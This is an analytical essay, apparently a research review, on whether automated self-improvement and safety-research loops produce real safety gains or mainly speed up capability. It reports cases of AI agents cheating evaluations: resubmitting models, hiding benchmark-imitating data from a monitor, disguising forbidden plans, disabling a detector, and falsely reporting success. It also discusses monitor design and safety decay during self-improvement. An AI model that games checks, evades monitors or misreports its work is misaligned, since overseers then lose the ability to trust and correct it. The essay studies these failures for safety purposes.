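Both readings fit the facts, but the experiment completed only half of a recursive process. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the version that Sonnet 5 trained was a better researcher than the one it started with. That test would be easy to run. The released Opus 4.8 already powers the AARs in their main experiments, so a laboratory could give the Sonnet-trained version the same job and compare the results.

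It is also uncertain whether Sonnet 5 could raise capability with so little training. Opus 4.8 probably could already behave honestly and needed only a slight adjustment to do so consistently. A few thousand template-based examples seem much less likely to teach a frontier model new coding skills. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who can run post-training than about how much capability a similar run would add.

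It also provides some evidence against the view that automation favours capability because capability is easier to score. Sonnet 5 achieved 90% of the released model's alignment score, while TrainExplorer closed about 72% of the gap between the base models and the developers' own versions. The comparison is rough because the models, tests and computing budgets were very different, but it gives no sign that alignment lagged behind capability on tasks where both had usable scores.

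### How much acceleration is already under way

A lab that already automates its capability research has less to gain from converting a safety loop. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, because it gave METR access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

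The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, also very uncertain, that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If these figures are right, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year, and AI contributed roughly ten months of the extra year.

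The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

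According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration of its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

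Supporters of safety loops can use these findings to argue that the AAR study adds little to Anthropic's capability work. The company was already speeding up, and the AARs ran on a model it had released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three newer models that had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased.

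Critics can point to another part of METR's assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The AARs choose, run and revise experiments by themselves. A safety project that gets them to do this reliably could help develop the kind of automation that capability research still mostly lacks.

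This is a good argument for caution inside a frontier laboratory, where the same staff and software can move between safety and capability work. But it doesn't show that the safety project speeds up autonomous research by much. A company with a strong commercial reason to automate capability research would probably develop similar tools anyway, and may already have them.

### What publishing a loop adds

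The effect of publishing a loop depends on who gains from it and how soon they would have built one themselves. A leading laboratory may gain almost nothing, while a developer further behind could save months of work. The AAR harness is also cheap to use. At about $4 an hour per AAR, running five for 48 hours costs roughly $960 in model charges, plus the computing power for training.

Results on PostTrainBench suggest that a good harness can help a weaker model a great deal. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.7 did no better than the untrained base models in a general-purpose harness. *TrainExplorer* lists a score of 33.4% for the same model in ANDES, a system that gives the agent a tool for creating training data, which is slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8's score in Claude Code.

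Helping developers who are behind doesn't necessarily make a dangerous capability arrive sooner, because the leader may still reach it first. Such help matters more if the leader wants to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading laboratory would reach a dangerous milestone in month 24 and its nearest rival in month 32, and that a published loop moves the rival's date up to month 29.

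| | Without the published loop | With the published loop |
|---|---|---|
| Leader doesn't pause | Leader first, month 24 | Leader first, month 24 |
| Leader pauses for six months | Leader first, month 30 | Rival first, month 29 |

If the leader keeps going, publishing the loop doesn't change when anyone first reaches the milestone. If the leader would have paused for safety work, publishing the loop lets the rival overtake it, so the leader may decide not to pause. The second case became more relevant in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow capability improvements.

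Anthropic accepts that details of a method can help competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only reason. But if Anthropic makes this argument about its capability methods, it can't easily assume that publishing a safety loop could never have a similar effect.

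The best reply for the AAR harness is that a developer who wants to raise capability has more suitable options. Several teams have published systems built for PostTrainBench, the DGM's code has been public since 2025, and a code release is planned for TrainExplorer. Converting the AAR harness would be easy, but starting with a capability loop would be easier. The harness therefore probably adds little to what is already available. A safety loop would add more if it were clearly better than public capability loops, or the first to work on frontier models.

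Researchers could reduce the remaining risk by publishing the safety tests and training recipes while restricting access to the harness. Other safety teams could then check whether a trained model improved, and most of what is useful for capability would stay private. But those teams would find it harder to check how the loop reached its results or to run it on a new failure. Small safety groups would lose the most, since they are the least able to build their own harness.

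## Whether the safety gains are real and last

A safety-targeted loop advances safety only if its rising score reflects a real and lasting change in behaviour. Suppose a developer uses such a loop to reduce an agent's false test reports. The rate appears to fall from 20% of runs to 5%, and the agent also gets better at coding, but an independent audit later finds a rate of 19%. Most of the improvement was then in coding, even though the developer was aiming for safety.

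The loop might raise its safety score without making the system safer, researchers might misread the evidence, or later changes to the system might undo the gain. All three problems would hurt safety more than capability if people notice coding failures sooner than safety failures.

### Cheating and inflated scores

The DGM has already shown that a loop can reach a perfect safety score by disabling the detector, so Chen and colleagues searched for cheating in all 1,601 methods that their AARs proposed. After each run, a monitor split the record of each AAR's work, including its written reasoning, into chunks and rated how suspicious each chunk was from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 then read every flagged record in full. This process confirmed cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), none of which became a reported method.

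The AAR resubmitted an unchanged model in 26 of the 39 cases, to try for a better score through random variation. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one description. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

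This is reassuring about the study's results but less reassuring about the approach, because the figure covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. The AARs often wrote down what they were doing and, Chen and colleagues note, did not try hard to avoid detection. An automated researcher more intent on a high score could manipulate the evaluation, overfit the held-out data, report only its best runs or tamper with the scoring. Chen and colleagues suggest using AARs to develop better monitoring, and training AARs so that their reasoning reveals more of what they are doing.

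A high score can also be misleading when nobody cheats, because the method may not work on other benchmarks. One team of AARs optimized for a single prompt injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

Optimizing for several benchmarks works better, but the score is still an imperfect guide. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard using Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

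| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came from the lower half of the leaderboard. The winning method for reducing deception made the model no safer than a middling one did, although it took the AARs many more attempts to find. The benchmarks may not distinguish between good methods beyond a certain point, or small models may not be able to get much safer in half an hour of training. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations, or to rule out slow but steady gains.

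The same winning method closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks, but in the audit it moved the model only about 28% of the way from its original rating to a perfect one. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the audit is designed to find a model's worst behaviour. Even so, the improvement looks much larger on the benchmarks than in the audit. For prompt injection, the audit rating moved about 86% of the way to perfect, so the discrepancy varies a lot between types of failure.

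In another experiment, AARs could test only methods that a judge considered novel. For sycophancy, this restriction produced a higher benchmark score than the usual search, but the resulting model did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the novel method did much better in the audit. A developer who looked only at the benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

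### Convincing errors

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, worry about honest mistakes. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, and argue that automated alignment research could still convince people that a dangerous model is safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before deploying a new model, developers need an overall estimate of how likely it is to be scheming.
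2. They can't safely measure this by giving a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies.
3. These judgments have no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors in them. An AI system trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.
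4. Even if every study is sound, developers may combine the results badly because the studies share assumptions.
5. Most sciences correct their mistakes over time, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

An invented example shows how much the fourth step could matter. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer. It passes ten safety studies, each of which a safe model would certainly pass and a scheming model would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to

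1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

If there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would let any scheming model pass, a scheming model would pass all ten about 10% of the time. The chance that this model is scheming would then be about 9%, some 90 times higher than without that risk. Checking the studies one by one would barely reveal the problem, because it raises each study's chance of missing a scheming model only from 50% to 55%.

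Bowkis and colleagues expect research done by AIs to make this worse. AI researchers built on the same model share training data and weaknesses, and can produce more work than people have time to check. They may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. Eventually, the research may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

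Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, though they cite evidence that current models make serious errors on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people can catch many of these errors fairly easily, so evidence that errors are common doesn't show that they will become undetectable.

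Bowkis and colleagues largely allow for Chen and colleagues' reply that benchmarks decide which AAR methods succeed. They describe AI systems that optimize for alignment metrics as an early stage of automation, in which people still make most of the important judgments. One of those judgments is whether a better score means a better model, and the deception audits show that this can be hard to judge even for a known failure with good benchmarks.

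A blind spot common to Claude models could also affect several of the AAR study's checks. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the AARs, approved their code and reviewed suspected cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits. The benchmarks that use fixed rules instead of an AI judge provide some protection.

The reply also gives little support to any broader claim that AARs could make a whole model safe, because someone would still have to decide which failures to test and what the combined results mean. Capability is usually easier to measure than safety, so a laboratory that automated research on both could get roughly the capability it measured but less safety than it thought.

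### Safety loss during self-improvement

A real safety gain may disappear as the system keeps changing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improved themselves at ordinary tasks, with no safety goal. They call the unintended harm that can result "misevolution", and looked for it in agents that changed their models, memories, tools or workflows.

One study tested self-training systems including Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. This kind of self-training made every model tested less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In repeated tests over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

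Changes to memory had a similar effect without any training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had learned. With those summaries in its input, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. In a simulated customer service job, an agent began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings after granting just one unreasonable refund and receiving a high rating.

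The workflow experiment began with an agent that wrote a single answer to each coding problem. After 20 rounds of optimization, it wrote three answers and picked the best. The picking step favoured more detailed answers, including to harmful requests, even though the change looks harmless.

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for both. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and told the other agent to pay attention to safety in its picking step.

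| Attack success rate | Before self-improvement | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies reversed a little over a third of the damage in the first case and about a fifth in the second. For an Absolute Zero model, a short round of safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the starting level. These were preliminary attempts, so stronger remedies might work better.

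The tool experiments are weaker evidence of decay because they mostly measured how careless agents were, not whether they had become more careless. When asked to adopt software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to assess the software's safety before adopting it raised that rate to 69.0%.

These findings partly support the critics, because they show that an ordinary capability loop can wear away safety that developers worked to create, even without changing the model's weights. The AARs and ReSI trained their improvements into the weights, but those improvements may not hold if a developer later adds a memory or a new workflow. However, the loops that Shao and colleagues studied had no rule for rejecting unsafe changes, so supporters can reasonably take the results as a reason to put safety tests into every self-improvement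 loop, including those aimed at capability.

### When a loop keeps a known failure

Safety tests help only if the loop acts on the results. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a test exposes a failure. They had language models edit programs that must check for permission before acting, for example before writing a file. The models tried to make the programs cheaper to run while following all the permission rules.

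A program can save money by remembering an earlier approval and checking again only when the local permission record changes. Programs that did this passed every initial test. Zhang and colleagues then changed the service so that a permission could depend on a higher-level one. If someone withdrew the higher-level permission, the local record didn't change, so the program continued without authorization.

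They introduced such changes after four generations in 72 runs, divided equally among three editors. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail by not doing things they were allowed to do, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct, because they checked permission every time.

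In another 48 runs, Zhang and colleagues used search components from existing systems, including the DGM's functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. The archive stored each program's score under the old rules. In 22 runs, the loop kept the same unsafe program for 100 iterations because of these old scores, even though the archive contained a correct alternative.

Rescoring the programs with up-to-date tests solved the problem in all 48 runs, as measured by those tests. On separate tests with new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the loop kept using old scores. A developer who used the DGM to pursue a safety goal would therefore need to rescore its archive whenever the safety tests changed, and still need tests broad enough to catch new problems.

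A loop can also preserve a failure when the rules haven't changed. Many loops keep the current version if every proposed replacement fails. If the current version has failed too, the developer is then running a program they know is unsafe. This happened 14 times with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editors. Each time, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while going back to the original restored safety.

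The starting point for repairs also mattered. Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and gave the editors six generations to fix them. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors had worked from the failed version, compared with one when they had worked from the original. Most of this difference came from Qwen3 Coder, so better editors may depend less on a good starting point.

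These safeguards did not cancel out the benefits of self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested two safeguards in the main study of 288 matched sets of runs. One ran the full set of tests from the beginning, and the other could return to any earlier version that passed the current tests. With either safeguard, the final programs were fully correct, and their running costs were on average more than 43% below the original, excluding the cost of testing.

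The experiments assume that developers have a correct original program, clear permission rules and accurate tests. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research often lacks these. The editors also stayed the same throughout, so the study can't show what happens when the system making the changes also changes.

The problem also did not clearly appear in a more natural setting. Zhang and colleagues let models improve agents for airline and retail customer service, then checked whether the agents would act after a customer had withdrawn consent. The agents proposed an unauthorized action in 63 of 672 cases before self-improvement and 57 of 672 after six generations.

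### How far the gains generalize

The AARs' gains have the broadest support among the automated loops. They persisted on the held-out benchmarks and in most of the audits, while ReSI's gains extended to an attack method not used in its training.

The AARs' methods also worked on larger models, but Chen and colleagues had to train each larger model separately. The result shows that a developer can reuse the methods. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a model keeps its safety gains as the developer goes on training it to write code or do research. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also leaves this question open for the alignment training it examines.

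The closest evidence comes from training that people designed. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 independently built tests and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on a representative set of tests, so the safety gain did not come just from making the model more helpful.

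Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by about 10 points on average, compared with 36 for a model without the earlier training. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so extensive reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same protective effect. The result also may not hold when a model is trained to be more capable rather than to misbehave.

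The same work complicates the claim of differential progress. The model with beneficial traits solved 30.5% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 23.4% for the comparison model. It also refused slightly more everyday requests (2.7% against 1.5%). Its safety gains look real and fairly broad, but its capability changed too.

Other studies suggest that whether safety gains persist depends on the setting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined models trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI before their final stages of training. After later reasoning training, the effect persisted on multiple-choice questions and in chat, but not consistently when the models acted as agents. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that earlier safety training can protect a model during later reinforcement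 learning, because a model that rarely behaves harmfully is rarely rewarded for doing so. But it also finds that whether safety training reduces or increases harmful behaviour depends on how researchers design the training environment.

Further safety training can also cause new problems. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to respond similarly to related inputs. In 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave, the methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. In a self-improvement loop that measured only reward hacking, this result would have looked like progress.

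A developer may not need a safety gain to survive every later change if restoring it takes little effort, as Claude Sonnet 5's small training set for Opus 4.8 suggests it might. The developer would have to rerun the safety tests after each round of capability work, first checking that they still measured the right thing. If there were no reliable test for a failure, the developer might not notice that the gain had been lost.

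## How safety progress could be told apart from capability gain

A real and lasting safety gain can still come with a capability gain of any size. Researchers who build safety-targeted loops measure capability, but mainly to make sure they haven't damaged the model. To test for differential progress, they would have to measure capability gains as carefully as losses.

### Checks that only catch losses

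In the AAR study, Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a capability score clearly fell. For ReSI, Zheng and colleagues set only minimum levels for instruction following and compliance with harmless requests. Neither check limits how much capability can rise, so an update that raised the safety score by one point and every capability score by 20 would pass both. Passing shows that the safety gain did not come with a large loss of the tested abilities, which is worth knowing before releasing a model, but not that safety advanced more than capability. Both papers claim only that their methods largely preserved capability.

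ReSI's gate can also miss capability losses. It uses 50 harmless requests and 50 instruction-following prompts, but no questions that test reasoning or knowledge. Zheng and colleagues measured those abilities separately in the final evaluation, so the loop could accept an update that weakened the model's reasoning or knowledge.

### ReSI's capability scores

The final evaluation used 198 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Zheng and colleagues also tested models trained with A3 and MAGIC, the two other safety-training methods.

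| Correct answers | Original | A3 | MAGIC | ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 83.84% | 86.36% | 86.87% | 86.87% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 85.70% | 85.00% | 86.00% | 84.90% |
| Ministral, GPQA-Diamond | 71.21% | 66.67% | 68.18% | 66.16% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Pro | 73.40% | 68.70% | 70.50% | 70.10% |
| DeepSeek, GPQA-Diamond | 87.37% | 88.38% | 81.31% | 88.38% |
| DeepSeek, MMLU-Pro | 87.20% | 86.10% | 80.40% | 86.30% |
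| Safin, GPQA-Diamond | 72.22% | 73.74% | not tested | 73.74% |
| Safin, MMLU-Pro | 77.10% | 77.40% | not tested | 79.40% |

After ReSI, Qwen answered six more GPQA questions correctly and eight fewer MMLU-Pro questions. A rough 95% margin of error for a change like this is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n),

where p and q are the shares of correct answers before and after training, and n is the number of questions. This gives about 7 points for Qwen's GPQA score and 3 points for its MMLU-Pro score. The actual changes were 3.0 and −0.8 points, so Qwen may have become slightly more capable, slightly less capable or neither.

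Both versions answered the same questions, but the formula assumes they answered different ones. Accounting for this can make the comparison more precise, depending on how many answers changed. If six answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If 16 became right and 10 became wrong, the net gain would still be six, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

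The other two methods also raised Qwen's GPQA score, by five and six questions, but these gains are not independent confirmation because all three comparisons use the same score for the original model. If the original had an unlucky run, every trained version would appear to have improved. Testing the original several times would take little compute and would help show whether this happened.

Ministral's losses are more convincing because all three methods lowered its GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores by about 3 to 5 points, and instruction following fell too. Each of ReSI's losses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro is within its margin of error, but chance is less likely to explain the same pattern on several tests. ReSI's gate did not measure science or general knowledge, so it accepted this model.

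The clearest change in the table came from MAGIC, which cut DeepSeek's MMLU-Pro score by 6.8 points, about twice the margin of error. But it barely improved DeepSeek's resistance to X-Teaming attacks, so the model lost capability and gained little safety. A training method's safety label is therefore weak evidence of how the method affects safety or capability.

By contrast, ReSI raised Safin's MMLU-Pro score by 2.3 points and its GPQA score by 1.5, though both changes could be noise. If the gains were real, Safin would have become both safer and more capable, and the gate would not have rejected the change.

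Across the four models, ReSI's versions answered one more GPQA question correctly out of 792, and 27 fewer MMLU-Pro questions out of 4,000. The average MMLU-Pro change was −0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so a large average gain on such questions is unlikely. But this margin leaves out differences between training runs, and Zheng and colleagues caution that their single-run comparisons don't establish statistical significance. Neither test covers coding or agentic tasks.

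### Two-sided capability checks

A better check would limit capability gains as well as losses. Before starting the loop, researchers would choose the capability tests and a margin m, then require the whole confidence interval for the change in capability to lie between −m and +m. Choosing in advance would stop them from reporting only the tests on which capability held steady.

In the AAR study, using fewer questions widens the confidence interval and makes the check easier to pass. With a two-sided check, a wider interval would make passing harder, because researchers would have to show that capability stayed about the same.

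At an accuracy of around 85%, measuring a change to within one point takes nearly 10,000 questions by the formula above. It takes about 3,800 if both versions answer the same questions and only a tenth of the answers change. Chen and colleagues used 700 questions across three benchmarks because they had to rerun the check for every method. Researchers could run a small check inside the loop and a large one on the few methods they intend to report.

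Cheating can distort the result even in a large test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and says that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and passes 10 more by cheating. If a safety loop stops the cheating and the agent then solves 53 honestly, its score falls from 60 to 53 even though its real ability has risen. Researchers would have to remove the cheated passes from both scores before comparing them.

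If differential progress means improving safety while capability stays steady, the natural test is a two-sided check, which an update fails if capability either falls or rises. But the check covers only the abilities that researchers think to measure, and a test that models have nearly mastered leaves little room to detect a gain. It is also unclear what to do with an update that fails because it makes the model more capable. Discarding an agent because it has started running its tests properly would make little sense as a safety measure, and few companies would do it. Researchers could instead accept the update and report the capability gain alongside the safety gain.

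### Running the same loop for capability

Researchers could also run the loop twice, once with a safety score and once with a capability score. Both runs would use the same starting model, computing budget, number of attempts and rules about training data, and would differ only in the score and the benchmarks behind it. This would replace rough comparisons between systems such as the AAR harness and TrainExplorer, which used different models and budgets.

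Suppose the safety run closes 40% of the gap on honesty and the capability run closes 5% of the gap on coding. That would suggest the loop is mainly useful for safety, at least on this model. If the capability run also closed 40% of its gap, anyone who copied the loop could get a good deal of capability from it. An extra run would be cheap for the AAR harness.

The DGM's coding and hallucination experiments are fairly close to this design, but they differed from each other in length and number of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues did not report coding scores for the agents from the hallucination experiment.

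The result would bear on the head-start reading because it would show what other people could do with the loop, but it wouldn't show how much time they would gain. Closing 40% of a gap in honesty is not the same amount of progress as closing 40% of a gap in coding, and capability researchers may already have a better loop. Running the test also requires someone to build the capability version. Using a small, old model and keeping the converted code private would limit the harm, but results from such a model would be a weaker guide to frontier models.

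### Comparing a loop with ordinary model growth

The above-trend reading requires an estimate of how much safety would have improved as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, but a correlation does not give the slope β. Researchers could estimate β from models of different sizes that a developer trained the same way without the loop, then subtract β × ΔC from the loop's safety gain.

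Some kinds of safety may hardly change as capability rises. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. The study found little connection between a model's size or capability and its security. ReSI's four original models show no obvious trend either. DeepSeek had the highest GPQA score but was far more vulnerable to X-Teaming attacks than Safin, which had a much lower GPQA score.

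The same may be true of cheating. In AISI's analysis of cybersecurity tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat, and AISI found no clear trend with capability. It concludes that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. A self-improvement loop that made an agent cheat less would then achieve something that capability gain alone does not reliably achieve.

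But the above-trend test is also very easy to pass when the slope is near zero. If capability growth normally added nothing to safety, a loop that raised safety by 2 points and capability by 20 would count as above trend. Critics would be unlikely to accept that as differential progress, so researchers would need to report the capability gain too.

The effect of capability growth alone is also hard to observe, since newer models have often had more safety training too. If developers were going to fix a failure anyway because customers complained, the slope would not show that either.

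### What Gray Swan's tracker can show

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, is useful here because it tests many developers' models on the same hazards. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

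These are all recent models from leading companies, so the differences suggest that capable models don't have to cheat at a high rate. According to iAfrica, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Those companies' training may discourage cheating, which would explain the ranking. The ranking also gives other developers reason to think they could do better.

However, the tracker compares finished products that differ in size, capability, training data and safety training, so it can't show which of these caused a low rate, or whether an automated loop contributed. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can solve more of the tasks honestly. Researchers could remove that advantage by using impossible tasks, which no model can complete without cheating.

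Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 again did well, but its rate was 11%, and the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Grok and Gemini cheated 78% and 75% of the time. The two benchmarks broadly agree on which companies' models cheat a lot, but not on how much. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, also says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help, so these benchmarks partly measure how models respond to particular instructions.

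A developer would learn more about what a loop achieved by running the same tests on one model before and after it. The tracker could still supply those tests. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls its findings, which makes it harder for a developer to choose a test that favors its model.

### Testing the improved agent on AI research

Critics worry most about faster AI research, which general capability tests measure only indirectly. For an agent that can do research, developers could measure this more directly by giving the original and improved versions the same research tasks. Half would target capability, such as raising a model's coding score, and half would target safety, such as reducing deception. They would then compare how much time and computing power each version needed to reach a given result.

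Speeding up safety and capability research equally would shorten any lead safety has. Suppose a safeguard needs 12 more months of work and a dangerous capability needs 18, so safety has a six-month lead. If the improved agent doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the safeguard arrives in 6 months and the dangerous capability in 9, which halves the lead to three months.

| Speed-up of safety research | Speed-up of capability research | Safeguard ready | Dangerous capability | Head start |
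|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | month 6 | month 9 | 3 months |
| 1.25 times | 1.25 times | month 9.6 | month 14.4 | 4.8 months |
| 2 times | 1.25 times | month 6 | month 14.4 | 8.4 months |

If capability research becomes 1.25 times as fast, safety research has to become about 1.43 times as fast to keep the original six-month margin. This is a demanding standard for a fix such as reliable tool use, which helps with both kinds of research.

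Of the possible experiments, this one comes closest to testing the head-start reading before the events happen. It would be noisy, as the wide confidence interval in TasteVal shows, and it could include only safety research that someone knows how to score. It also wouldn't work for the small models in the main AAR experiments, which probably can't do such research.

Short tests would also miss how people respond to a more trustworthy agent. For example, a laboratory might let it run ten times as many experiments overnight. To detect such responses, the laboratory could randomly assign teams to use either the original or the improved version for a few weeks, then compare how much research each team completed and how carefully people reviewed the results.

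### Disclosing whether a method was reused

No test on the day of publication can show what a company does with a loop afterwards. The company would have to say whether it later ran the loop with a capability score, used its code in other projects, or brought forward a release because of the safety gain. An update after six or twelve months would be more informative than a promise at the start.

Companies already collect some of the necessary records. Inc. Russia reports that Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figures appeared in a letter that AISI's leaders published on November 30. A company that can count how much of its research is led by AI could probably also record how much of that work is for safety and how much for capability.

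AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, including some on the transparency of automated research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also call for giving the US government and public more visibility into automated AI research. If such research became too dangerous, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to work that makes further automation safer. That policy depends on telling the two kinds of work apart, because a company could otherwise keep running a capability loop and call it safety research.

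Disclosure would give outsiders evidence about the head start, which they can't get from a model's scores. The AI Security Institute's technical primer warns that faster capability progress could outpace people's ability to assess risks and develop safeguards. A reuse report could show whether a safety project had contributed to the faster progress.

Reuse of safety work in capability research is hard to define and trace. Researchers who move from a safety team to a capability team take ideas with them, and unlike copied code, this leaves no record. Companies also have commercial reasons to disclose little. An independent evaluator with access to internal records, as METR had at Anthropic, could check a company's account without publishing the details. Even a complete account would leave out what teams outside the company did with a self-improvement loop once it was public.
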